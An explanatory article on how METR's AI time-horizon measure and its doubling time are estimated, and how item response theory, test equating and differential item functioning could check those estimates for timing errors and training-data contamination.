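# How task choice and success thresholds shape estimates of AI progress

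## What is a time horizon, and how does it yield a doubling time?

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task that it has a given chance, usually 50 percent, of completing. Length is measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take such a person an hour, more often on shorter tasks and less often on longer ones. The measure comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. It became well known mostly through one chart, in which METR plotted the horizons of leading models against their release dates and found exponential growth. The doubling time describes the speed of this growth as the time it takes for the horizon of the best available models to double.

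A benchmark, a fixed set of test problems with a score, can rank models only while some of them pass and others fail. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would score zero on a test hard enough for the models of 2025, while every recent model would get full marks on a test that suited GPT-2. To put both on one scale, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, adopted the researcher Richard Ngo's 2023 idea of rating AI systems by how long their tasks take people. Task length is a sensible measure, according to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), because AI agents seem to have more trouble stringing many actions together than with any single step.

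### Tasks, people and runs

METR's first task suite, TH1, held 170 tasks from three collections. Most of them, 97, came from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), which covers software, machine learning, cybersecurity and some general reasoning. Its tasks take people from a minute to 30 hours. A one-minute task is to find a simple fact on Wikipedia. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and a 56-minute task is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster on a graphics processor. RE-Bench, the second collection, supplied seven open-ended problems in machine learning research, all rated at eight hours.

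GPT-3 fails all of these tasks. METR assumed the same of GPT-2, which cannot take in enough text to attempt them. To extend the record back before 2023, METR wrote a third collection, Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), with 66 one-step tasks that take between one and 30 seconds. One task is to pick, from four file names, the file most likely to contain a password. GPT-2 gets 40 percent of SWAA right, GPT-3 gets 65 percent, and GPT-4 gets nearly all of it.

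Many tasks belong to a task family, a group of similar tasks such as building a small crossword and a larger one. A model that can do one task in a family tends to be able to do the others, so ten crosswords provide less information than ten unrelated tasks. Kwa and colleagues therefore gave each task in a family of n tasks a weight of 1/√n, so that a family of nine counts as much as three standalone tasks.

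The human times come mostly from paid trials. METR hired professionals who averaged about five years' experience, put them in the same computing environment as the AI agents, recorded their screens, and offered bonuses for success and speed. Each timed attempt is called a baseline, and the person making it a baseliner. The paper draws on more than 800 baselines, totaling 2,529 hours of work. A task's human time is normally the geometric mean of its successful baselines, which is calculated by averaging the logarithms of the times. If one person needs 30 minutes and another needs two hours, the geometric mean is 60 minutes and the ordinary average is 75. Kwa and colleagues preferred the geometric mean because a few very slow attempts distort it less and it predicts the models' success better.

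The researchers dropped failed attempts because people often gave up for reasons that don't apply to models, such as boredom or a pay scheme that rewarded moving on to an easier task. For 21 HCAST tasks, they had to estimate the time themselves. RE-Bench instead fixes the time at eight hours and measures how good a result people reach. SWAA needed its own timing software because the usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds of overhead, too much for timing a two-second task. All these times are noisy and may also be biased.

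A model attempts each task several times, about eight in the original study. It works through a scaffold, a program that lets it run commands and see the results. Code then scores the outcome, and each run counts as either a pass or a failure. Some tasks have only a right and a wrong answer. Others return a score on a continuous scale, and for those METR set a pass mark at human level. On HCAST, the pass mark is the target the baseliners were aiming for. On RE-Bench, it is the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

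### From passes and failures to a horizon

Suppose a model, B, tries each of nine tasks ten times. The numbers below are invented, and the last column shows the predictions of a curve explained in the next paragraphs.

| Human time of task | Passes out of 10 | Passes predicted by the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 10 | 9.6 |
| 4 minutes | 9 | 9.2 |
| 8 minutes | 8 | 8.3 |
| 16 minutes | 6 | 6.9 |
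| 32 minutes | 6 | 5.0 |
| 64 minutes | 3 | 3.1 |
| 128 minutes | 2 | 1.7 |
| 256 minutes | 1 | 0.8 |
| 512 minutes | 0 | 0.4 |

The passes thin out as tasks get longer, though not perfectly evenly. METR summarises such a record with a success curve, an S-shaped line that gives the chance of success at any task length:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

Here p is the probability that the model passes the task, and t is the task's human time. The two unknowns, h and β, describe the model. Its 50 percent time horizon is h, and the slope β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, log h − log t is zero, exp(0) is 1, and p is one half. Because the formula uses logarithms, ratios between task lengths matter rather than differences, so going from 10 to 20 minutes is as big a step as going from 10 to 20 hours. With logarithms to base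 2, log h − log t is the number of doublings between the task and the horizon.

Model B's horizon is easy to estimate by eye. It passes 8 times in 10 at 8 minutes and 2 times in 10 at 128 minutes, and these rates are equally far above and below one half. The horizon h is therefore about 32 minutes, the midpoint on a scale of doublings, two doublings from either end. At 8 minutes, the odds of passing are 4 to 1. Dividing the natural logarithm of 4, which is 1.39, by two doublings gives a slope β of about 0.7. A computer fit to all nine rows also puts the horizon at 32 minutes, but with a slope nearer 0.8, because the model passes every time at 2 minutes and never at 512, which makes the curve a little steeper. The fitted curve crosses 80 percent at just under 10 minutes, which is the 80 percent horizon.

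Model B passed the 32-minute task six times out of ten, not five. The horizon is read from the fitted curve, and every task in the suite affects where that curve lies, including tasks much shorter or longer than the horizon. Kwa and colleagues call the fit to METR's real data fairly good, apart from a sudden drop in success between the SWAA tasks and the shortest HCAST tasks. The method gave a horizon of 39 minutes for o1, a 2024 OpenAI model.

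### What a two-hour horizon does not mean

The hours in a two-hour horizon measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. They are often mistaken for the time a model can work by itself. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an agent that completes a two-hour task is typically several times faster than the person, partly because it writes in one go what people write in several drafts. Hours also do not add up across separate jobs. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could divide them among themselves.

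A model can complete some tasks longer than its time horizon and fail some shorter ones. Model B, with a horizon of 32 minutes, once finished a task of more than four hours and sometimes failed one of four minutes. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* is therefore wrong to open by describing the measure as the longest task that the model can complete, though it gives the correct definition further down.

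Near a model's 50 percent horizon, success depends more on the particular task than on chance variation between runs. METR looked at how GPT-5, OpenAI's August 2025 model, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. Its horizon at the time was 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 passed about a third of the tasks on every run, failed another third on every run, and had mixed results on the rest. So most of the uncertainty about a two-hour task is about which of these groups it belongs to, which can't be determined from human completion time alone. Running the model again doesn't help with tasks it always fails.

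The two hours also depend on who does the task. The tasks are mostly software work with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the baseliners had no prior familiarity with them. When Kwa and colleagues gave a handful of real issues from one of METR's own code repositories to outside contractors, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. METR advises thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. A 50 percent chance of success on such a task may still be of little use. One of the paper's main authors, writing for METR, points out that some work is worth handing over only at success rates of 98 percent or more.

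### From horizons to a doubling time

Now give model B an older and a newer relative, also invented.

| Model | Release | 50 percent horizon | Horizon as a power of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | January 2024 | 8 minutes | 3 |
| B | January 2025 | 32 minutes | 5 |
| C | January 2026 | 128 minutes | 7 |

The three points would curve upwards on an ordinary plot, but they lie on a straight line on a log plot, where each step up the vertical axis is a doubling. The line rises from 3 to 7 in 24 months, which is four doublings, so the doubling time is six months. In general, if the line is log₂ h = a + b × date, then b is the number of doublings per month and the doubling time is 1/b months. The constant a sets the height of the line and doesn't affect the doubling time.

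Real models scatter around the line, and Kwa and colleagues fitted it by least squares, the standard method, which minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. Their models ranged from GPT-2, with a horizon of two seconds, to OpenAI's o3 of April 2025, with 110 minutes, a rise of nearly twelve doublings in a little over six years. The endpoints alone would give a doubling time of just over six months, but o3 sits above the trend, and the line through all the models gives 207 days. To see how much this result depended on the particular sample, the researchers recomputed it 10,000 times on random resamplings of their task families, tasks and runs. The doubling time fell between 166 and 240 days in 95 percent of cases.

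METR's headline figures have shortened since:

- About 7 months for leading models released from 2019 to 2025, the result that Kwa and colleagues first published in March 2025.
- A little over 4 months (131 days) for models released since 2023, published in January 2026, when METR (2026) moved to an enlarged suite of 228 tasks, TH1.1.

That November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in a METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

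### Which errors change the doubling time

Measurement errors can shift the level, meaning the size of a given model's horizon, or change how fast horizons appear to grow. The three invented models are enough to show the difference. In the table, the second column gives the horizons as first recorded, and each later column gives them after a particular error is corrected.

| Model | As recorded | All tasks really take twice as long | Short tasks really take longer, long ones do not | Newer models had a growing unfair advantage |
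|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 min | 16 min | 32 min | 8 min |
| B | 32 min | 64 min | 64 min | 23 min |
| C | 128 min | 256 min | 128 min | 64 min |
| Doubling time | 6 months | 6 months | 12 months | 8 months |

Doubling the human time for every task doubles every horizon. On the log plot, the whole line moves up by one doubling and its slope stays the same, so the doubling time remains six months. The same holds for any constant factor. If METR had hired people who were three times slower on every task, all its horizons would be three times longer and the growth rate would be identical.

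An error that depends on task length changes the slope of the line. In the fourth column, the test's designers recorded short tasks at a quarter of their true times, medium tasks at half, and long tasks correctly. Weak models' horizons depend on short tasks and strong models' on long ones, so the error made weak models look weaker than they were and exaggerated the growth. Suppose the recorded time of a task is c × t^k, where t is its true time. Then the recorded horizon is c × h^k, where h is the true horizon, and its logarithm is log c + k log h. The constant c doesn't affect the growth rate, but k multiplies it, so the recorded doubling time is the true one divided by k. In this example k is 2, so a true doubling time of twelve months is recorded as six.

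The last column shows an error tied to release date. Suppose newer models had seen more of the test material in training, enough to inflate B's horizon by 41 percent and double C's. One of the four doublings between A and C would then be spurious. The remaining three doublings in 24 months give a doubling time of eight months.

Kwa and colleagues found what looks like a length-dependent error when they tried their method on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of bug fixes from open-source projects. Its human times are annotators' guesses, sorted into broad bands. Time horizons on this set doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024's models on METR's own tasks. The researchers then had baseliners do six of the fixes. They had entered 3.9 minutes for each of the four fixes in the "under 15 minutes" band, but these took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, a geometric mean of 33. The two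 fixes in the one-to-four-hour band took between two and three hours, close to the two hours entered. The longer fixes were therefore about 31 times as long as the short ones by the entered times, or five doublings, but only four times as long by the baseliners' times, or two doublings. If those six fixes were typical, correcting the times would lengthen the doubling time from 70 days to roughly 170. Six tasks are far too few to make that figure reliable, but they are enough to make the 70-day estimate doubtful.

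Such a timing error matters less when the suite's tasks span a wider range of lengths. METR's tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000, or about 13 doublings. If the longest tasks were mistimed by a factor of two relative to the shortest, with the error growing steadily in between, the error would amount to one doubling in 13, and the doubling time would be off by about 8 percent. The same error matters more when the trend covers only recent models, because their horizons span fewer doublings.

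Chance in the choice of tasks mostly affects the level of the estimated horizons rather than their growth rate. Tasks that take humans the same time vary widely in how hard they are for models, and a suite that happens to contain many easy ones raises every model's horizon. For this reason, Kwa and colleagues have more confidence in the growth rate than in any one model's horizon. The uncertainty about single models is large. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model of November 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

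Forecasts are more sensitive to errors in the growth rate than to errors in the current horizon. Kwa and colleagues calculated when a model would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours), starting from o1's 39 minutes and assuming a doubling time of 218 days. The gap is about eight doublings, or 4.8 years. If o1's true horizon were half as long as they estimated, the date would be one doubling later, or about seven months. If the true doubling time were twice as long, the date would be 4.8 years later.

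An outside reanalysis also found that the growth rate is more robust than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variant, while a systematic timing error as large as the usual spread between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The available data were not enough to test for one possible bias, which varies with task length. If METR's stronger baseliners tended to get the harder tasks, the recorded times for long tasks are too short compared with those for short tasks, and horizons have been growing faster than the chart shows.

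## What do item response theory, test equating and differential item functioning do?

Errors that vary with task length or release date change the doubling time, and exam setters have long dealt with errors of the same kind. A school exam has new questions and new pupils every year. If more pupils pass, the pupils may be more able, the questions may be easier, or some questions may have leaked. Psychometrics, the statistics of human testing, has methods for telling these explanations apart. Item response theory (IRT) estimates the test-takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together. Test equating puts scores from two tests on one scale. Differential item functioning (DIF) analysis checks whether one group does better on a question than another group of equal ability.

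All three methods start from a table with a row for each test-taker, a column for each question or task (an item), and a pass or fail in each cell. Truong, Goodman and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Measurement Science Roadmap* that exams and AI benchmarks both produce such tables, and the same mathematics applies to both.

### Ability and difficulty

The simplest IRT model is named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It gives each test-taker an ability θ and each item a difficulty b, and the chance p of a pass depends only on the gap between them:

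p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of passing. The chance is 73 percent for a model one unit above the task's difficulty, 88 percent for a model two units above, and 27 percent for a model one unit below. The unit is the logit, an increase of one in the natural logarithm of the odds of passing.

Suppose a strong model passes an easy task 88 percent of the time and a harder task 73 percent, while a weak model passes them 50 and 27 percent of the time. In logits, the strong model's results are 2 and 1, and the weak model's are 0 and −1, so the harder task is one logit harder for both. Rasch wanted this kind of invariance, in which a comparison of two items does not depend on who took them and a comparison of two people does not depend on which items they took. Equating relies on this invariance, and a DIF analysis tests whether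 it holds.

Some tasks separate strong models from weak ones better than others do. The two-parameter model therefore adds a discrimination a for each item:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

If a is 2, a model one unit above the task's difficulty passes 88 percent of the time and a model one unit below passes 12 percent. If a is 0.5, the figures are 62 and 38 percent, so a pass is much weaker evidence of the model's ability. A three-parameter version adds a floor for lucky guesses, such as 25 percent on a question with four options.

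METR's success curve has the same form, with the logarithm of the time horizon in place of ability and the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) therefore describes METR's method as an application of IRT. Unlike the two-parameter model, which gives each task its own slope, METR's method gives each AI model its own slope. More importantly, METR bases difficulty on human time instead of estimating it from the results, so two tasks that take people an hour count as equally hard even if every model passes one and fails the other. IRT can estimate each task's difficulty from the passes and failures alone, and researchers can check the human times against those estimates.

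### Why ability needs an outside anchor

The predictions depend on θ and b only through the gap between them, so the ability scale has no natural zero. Suppose a new model has an ability of 2 and its predecessor had 1. If we add 9 to every ability and every difficulty, the models move to 11 and 10 and every predicted pass rate stays the same, but the new model's ability is now 10 percent higher than its predecessor's instead of double. In the two-parameter model, the scale has no natural unit either, because we can triple all abilities and difficulties and divide every discrimination by three without changing any prediction.

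Shifting or stretching an IRT ability scale does not change the ratio between two gains. If abilities rose by one unit in 2024 and two units in 2025, the second gain remains twice the first after any such change. IRT can therefore show growth speeding up or slowing down without data on how long tasks take humans. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one ability score, works this way. IRT cannot provide a doubling time unless the scale is linked to a quantity for which doubling is meaningful.

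Reading tests had the same problem. Stenner (1996), in *Measuring Reading Comprehension with the Lexile Framework*, gives the example of a weak school and a strong one that set their pupils the same questions. Each analysis puts its zero at the local average, so the same question looks harder at the weak school, and the two sets of results are not comparable. Stenner's solution was to tie the scale to text. An equation using sentence length and word frequency predicts how hard a passage is, and two kinds of text then fix the scale, much as freezing and boiling water fix a thermometer. Children's first reading books, at −3.3 logits, get 200 Lexiles, and an encyclopedia, at about 2.3 logits, gets 1,200. The conversion is

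Lexiles = 180 × (logits + 3.3) + 200

so a passage at 0 logits comes out at 794 Lexiles.

A reader's Lexile score is the difficulty of the text on which the reader is expected to get 75 percent of the questions right. That percentage is a convention, like METR's 50 percent success threshold. Under the Rasch model, using 50 percent instead would add about 200 Lexiles to every reader's score and leave the differences between readers unchanged.

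Stenner's equation predicted difficulty well on nine published reading tests, with an average correlation of 0.84, or 0.93 after corrections for measurement error and for tests that covered a narrow range. It failed on poems, recipes, menus and shopping lists, which Stenner left out. An anchor can work for one kind of item and fail for another, and this could also be true of human time.

One advantage of human time over Lexiles as an anchor is that minutes have a real zero, so a two-hour task takes twice as long as a one-hour task. Stenner chose 200 as the lower value on the Lexile scale simply to avoid negative scores, so a reader at 1,000 Lexiles is not twice as good as a reader at 500. With human time as the anchor, a fixed gain in ability corresponds to multiplying the task length by a fixed factor, which makes it possible to calculate a doubling time.

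In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) did the two steps separately. They fitted a two-parameter model to results from METR's tasks and four other benchmarks, then fitted a straight line relating the latent difficulty of METR's tasks to the logarithm of their human times. The line accounted for 81 percent of the variance. Each additional unit of difficulty corresponded to a 2.26-fold increase in task length, so a doubling of task length corresponded to 0.85 units. By this conversion, the horizons of leading models doubled about every six months.

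The estimated doubling time depends as much on the conversion from ability to task length as on the models' results. If one unit of ability had corresponded to tasks only 1.5 times as long, doubling the task length would have taken 1.71 units, and the same gains in ability would have given a doubling time of about 12 months. Liu and colleagues and METR both assume a straight-line relationship between ability and the log of task time, but Nguyen and Fithian do not.

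### Putting two tests on one scale

Test-makers replace old questions, and METR has replaced its task suite as models outgrew it. The most common way to keep scores comparable is to include some old items in the new test. Each group takes its own test, and the shared items link the two. Doctors can also use this method to link rating scales. *Equalização das escalas NESSCA e SARA* (2020) linked two scales for Machado–Joseph disease, an inherited movement disorder, through their shared items, using records from 227 patients.

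Suppose an old and a new suite share four tasks. An analyst fits a Rasch model to each suite separately, each time setting the average ability of the models that took that suite to zero.

| Shared task | Difficulty on the old scale | Difficulty on the new scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Average | 3.0 | 2.4 |

The tasks have not changed, but they look easier on the new scale because its zero is the average ability of a stronger group of models. To convert from the new scale to the old, the analyst adds 3.0 − 2.4 = 0.6 to every ability and difficulty. A model with an ability of 2.0 on the new scale has 2.6 on the old one. Before the link, both generations of models had an average ability of zero, so no progress was visible between them. On the old scale, the new generation's average is 0.6 higher than the old generation's.

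A shift is enough only if the two scales have the same unit. Suppose the four tasks had come out at 1.2, 2.0, 2.8 and 3.6 on the new scale. Their average is still 2.4, but they are 0.8 apart instead of 1.0. The analyst must multiply the new scale by 1.25, after which the averages agree and no shift is necessary. This also widens the gaps between the new models by a quarter. If ability stands for log horizon, the doubling time estimated from those models becomes a fifth shorter.

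Both calculations assume that the shared tasks are as hard as before, relative to the other tasks. If the shared tasks had been on the internet for two years and the new models had trained on the solutions, the tasks would look easier for a reason unrelated to general ability. If this accounted for half of the 0.6, the real progress would be 0.3, and the link would give twice that much. Changes in scoring or in the models' scaffold have the same effect if they make the shared tasks easier than they were.

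The two tests must also measure the same ability. If the old suite is mostly programming and the new one mostly cybersecurity, no constant will convert one score into the other for every model. The tests must share enough tasks, too, and those tasks must cover a wide range of difficulty. If the shift varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of the link is 0.25 with four shared tasks and 0.1 with 25. If the shared tasks are all easy, they provide little evidence about whether the scale has stretched at the hard end.

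AI evaluators can link two tests by giving both to the same test-takers. Examiners can rarely do this, because people seldom have time to sit every paper and they learn between sittings. A model whose parameters have not changed does not learn from the first test, so it can take a new suite years later if its developer still offers it. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) used language models as the link in this way. It split large benchmarks into parts, fitted each part separately, and aligned the scales so that the same models' results matched.

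Even so, two tests may have too few models in common to link them reliably. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared six models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, with their scores on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The stretch factor between the two was 0.98 in log odds, which is close to a pure shift, but 1.31 in plain percentages and 1.98 in logarithms of the percentages. Whether the new exam had merely shifted the scores therefore depended on the scale used. Costa also calculated that with six shared models, or the seven shared by METR's first two suites, an analyst could reliably detect a stretch only if it was about 25 percent or more. Detecting a stretch of 10 percent would take roughly 23 to 31 shared models, if their scores were as noisy and as spread out as those in the comparison.

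*Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) extends equating to many benchmarks at once. For each benchmark, it fits a curve that gives the expected score at every level of ability, using one ability scale for all benchmarks. Because every curve rises with ability, the method implies that all benchmarks rank the models in the same order. Real benchmarks rank them differently, so the method includes an optional correction for models that do unusually well or badly on a particular benchmark.

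### Tasks that favor one group of models

An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) when two groups of equal overall ability have different chances of passing it. A task is therefore not faulty just because newer models pass it more often than older ones. Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková (2026), in *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning*, distinguish two kinds. In uniform DIF, the item favors the same group at every level of ability, which IRT formulas represent as a different difficulty b for each group. In non-uniform DIF, the advantage changes with ability, and may even pass to the other group, because the discrimination a also differs. When an item works differently over time for the same test-takers, medical researchers call this response shift, and *Modeling repeated self-reported outcome data* (2021) treats it as a form of DIF with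 time in place of group.

The standard test for uniform DIF, the Mantel–Haenszel method, comes from biostatistics. The analyst sorts the test-takers into bands of similar ability and compares the groups only within each band. For newer and older models, the combined odds ratio is

α = Σ(Pₙ × Fₒ / N) / Σ(Fₙ × Pₒ / N)

Here Pₙ and Fₙ are the numbers of newer models in a band that pass and fail the task, Pₒ and Fₒ are the corresponding numbers for older models, N is the number of models in the band, and Σ is the sum over all bands. A ratio of 1 means no uniform DIF.

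For example, a single band might contain ten newer and ten older models of equal overall ability. If nine of the newer models and six of the older ones pass a task, the odds of passing are 9 to 1 for the newer models and 6 to 4, or 1.5 to 1, for the older ones. The odds ratio is 9 / 1.5 = 6, and the formula gives the same answer, (9 × 4) / (1 × 6) = 6. The Educational Testing Service, the American organization behind many standardized tests, converts this ratio to a scale by multiplying its natural logarithm by −2.35. Absolute values below 1 are negligible, and those of 1.5 or more are large. An odds ratio of 6 has an absolute value of 4.2 on this scale. The threshold for a large effect corresponds to an odds ratio of only 1.89, as when one group passes 50 percent of the time and the other about 35 percent.

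The bands keep real progress from looking like DIF. Suppose strong models pass another task 9 times in 10 and weak models 3 times in 10, whatever their age. If the newer models include 20 strong and 10 weak ones, and the older models include 10 strong and 20 weak ones, 70 percent of the newer models pass and 50 percent of the older ones. The odds ratio is 2.3 without bands, but 1 when strong and weak models are in separate bands.

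Non-uniform DIF can escape this test. If newer models do better than older ones in the weak band, by 6 passes in 10 to 3, but worse in the strong band, by 7 to 9, the two odds ratios are 3.5 and 0.26. The combined ratio is 1.26, which counts as negligible. A logistic regression can find the difference:

log odds of passing = k₀ + k₁θ + k₂G + k₃θG

G is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The DIF is uniform if k₃ is zero and k₂ is not, and non-uniform if k₃ is not zero.

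One such task hardly affects a trend, but many would. An odds ratio of 6 equals 1.79 logits. The success curve of model B, the invented model from the previous section, fell by about 0.8 logits for each doubling of task length. On an affected task, a newer model would therefore do as well as a model with a horizon 2.2 doublings longer. If a quarter of the tasks at every length gave newer models this advantage, their estimated horizons would be roughly half a doubling too long. If a record showed four doublings in two years, only about three and a half would be real, and the true doubling time would be about seven months instead of six.

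If every task gave newer models the same advantage, a DIF analysis would not detect it, because it would match each newer model with an older one that was actually more able, and their pass rates would agree on every task. To detect the advantage, the analyst has to match models on tasks known to be free of it, such as tasks that no developer could have seen.

A large odds ratio does not show that a task is unfair. Newer models may pass because the solution was in their training data, or because they can read longer files, which is a real improvement in their ability to do software work. Cichrová and colleagues advise removing an item if it draws on an extra skill that the test is not meant to measure, but say the item can reasonably stay if the skill is part of what the test is meant to measure.

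### DIF in AI benchmarks

Few people have run such analyses on AI systems. One obstacle is that the analyses require every model's result on every item. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that psychometric studies of benchmarks have remained isolated and hard to reproduce because these results are not released consistently.

Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, looked for DIF in HarmBench, a set of prompts that ask for harmful content, where a model passes by refusing. They compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models in three bands of ability, and used 5,000 simulated data sets without DIF to set the threshold for flagging an item. They flagged 13 of the 398 items. When they matched the models separately on direct requests, requests set inside a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text,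 only one flag remained.

The most likely explanation is that HarmBench measures several abilities. Whether a model reproduces a copyrighted text depends largely on what it memorized, and a total score mixes this with its tendency to refuse. Two models with equal totals can therefore differ on particular items even if those items aren't flawed. But Stewart and colleagues warn that separate matching can also hide real differences between developers, since it estimates ability from the same items being tested. METR's suite, which mixes software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, could also produce false flags if some developers' models were stronger in one field than in the others. The study also compared models available only through their developers with models anyone can download. Their average scores were 0.78 and 0.51, but no item showed DIF.

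Translating an item can also change how hard it is relative to the others. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested about 100 models on MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems, and a multilingual version of MMLU, each in several languages. The groups they compared were languages, with the same models tested in each. To allow for models being weaker in some languages overall, they aligned each language's scale with the English one, using the quarter of items whose difficulty rank varied least between languages. They then tested whether each remaining item was harder or easier than the alignment predicted, and traced the instability in difficulty to particular items, not to whole languages. Some MGSM problems kept almost the same difficulty rank in every language, while others moved across nearly the whole range.

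The number of items a DIF analysis flags depends partly on its threshold. Stewart and colleagues chose a threshold that made even one false flag in the whole set unlikely, while Dhar and colleagues accepted that about 5 percent of their flags would be false. Neither study compared models grouped by release date, the comparison that matters for a growth rate.

### What an analysis of METR's data would need

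No one appears to have published a formal DIF analysis of METR's data. Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed the data with IRT, as did Moss (2026) in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. Moss's standard model gave a doubling time of 4.3 months, close to METR's own. Nguyen and Fithian's model assumes that each task is equally difficult for all AI systems, an assumption that a DIF analysis would test.

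The main difficulty is the small number of test-takers. Stenner tried out the Lexile questions on about 3,000 students, while Nguyen and Fithian had results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. In the example with nine passes against six, the odds ratio of 6 is very large by the standards of educational testing, but with ten models on each side, chance would produce a gap that wide about three times in ten. Testing 228 tasks one at a time at the usual 5 percent level would also yield about 11 false flags if no task had any DIF. Pooling similar tasks, for example by task family, or comparing all public tasks with all private ones would be more informative.

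Another problem is that METR mostly tests leading models, so newer models are nearly always stronger than older ones, and few pairs of old and new models have equal ability. METR could get more such pairs by testing small recent models that are about as able as the leading models of a year or two earlier.

Successive models from one company share training data and methods, and Stewart and colleagues caution that they are not independent test-takers. Ten newer models from two companies may amount to little more than two observations if both companies trained on the same kind of task. An analysis would have to check that its result did not depend on one developer's models alone.

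Repeated runs cannot make up for the shortage of models. Nguyen and Fithian grouped runs by AI system and task, and found that 83 percent of the groups were unanimous, either all passes or all failures. If the runs had been independent, with success probabilities given by the fitted curves, only about 60 percent would have been unanimous. Runs of the same system on the same task are therefore strongly correlated. If the correlation were 0.5, eight runs would carry as much information as 1.8 independent ones, by the usual formula n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of runs and ρ their correlation. A DIF analysis that counted every run as a separate test-taker would find many spurious differences. Liu and colleagues avoided this in their IRT model by reducing each group of runs to a single pass or failure, but this discards the difference between a model that passes half the time and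 one that always passes.

Knowing how DIF varies with task length would be most useful for estimating the doubling time. If DIF favored newer models on long tasks, it would lengthen the horizons of the strongest recent models. The same advantage on tasks of a few seconds would hardly change those horizons, because these models already pass nearly all such tasks.

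## Does human time track how hard a task is for AI?

In its success curve, METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, so each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. If the relationship isn't linear, doubling the horizon is a larger advance at some task lengths than at others. The doubling time then depends partly on how long the leading models' horizons already are.

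On average, human time is a good guide to how hard a task is for AI. Kwa and colleagues averaged each task's success rate over all their models, and the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80 percent of the variance in those averages. But individual tasks can be much harder or easier for AI than their human time suggests. In two of the hardest tasks for their length, the AI must work out a hidden function when every probe is costly. In Moss's reanalysis, a task one standard deviation harder than usual for its length was as hard as a typical task 4.7 times as long, although some of that spread comes from errors in the human times.

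Scatter of this kind mostly makes the estimated level uncertain. A bend in the average relationship between human time and difficulty for AI could distort the estimated growth rate more. Moss found little curvature, but Nguyen and Fithian used a model that allowed the line to bend and found that it did.

### Replacing the straight line with a curve

Nguyen and Fithian used METR's public results for 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks of TH1.1, which fall into 79 families. For 29 percent of the tasks, the human time is an expert's estimate. Their starting point was a straight-line model with a single slope β for all AI systems:

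log odds of passing = α − β log₂ t

Here α is the AI system's ability and t is the task's human time. METR (2026) had already tried this single-slope version in a research note and found that it predicted unseen results better than METR's usual method, which gives each system its own slope. Nguyen and Fithian found the same on 11 of their 12 measures and used the single-slope version as their baseline.

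Their Model 1 makes one change:

log odds of passing = α − β f(log₂ t)

The function f converts human time into difficulty. It is a spline, a smooth curve made of short pieces joined end to end. It can be steep or flat but never fall, so longer tasks are never easier on average. All 26 systems share the same curve. METR had also tried splines, but they didn't beat the baseline, probably because METR fitted a separate one to each system.

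Model 2 adds three features of the data that Model 1 ignores:

- **Tasks of equal length differ in difficulty.** Each task has its own latent difficulty, which is the value of f at its human time plus a deviation. The typical size of the deviation can change with task length.
- **Families share some of that deviation.** If small crosswords are unusually hard for their length, large ones probably are too.
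- **Repeated runs resemble each other.** The model estimates how strongly runs of one system on one task are correlated and gives repeated runs less weight accordingly.

Model 2 calculates a system's chance of success at a given task length, such as one hour, by averaging over the range of difficulties that tasks of that length have. The 50 percent horizon is the length at which this average is one half.

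A flexible curve always fits existing data at least as well as a straight line, so a fair comparison needs tasks that were not used in fitting. Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 families into five groups, fitted each model to four of them and predicted the results on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been left out once. They kept each family within one group because otherwise the result on one crossword would help predict the result on another.

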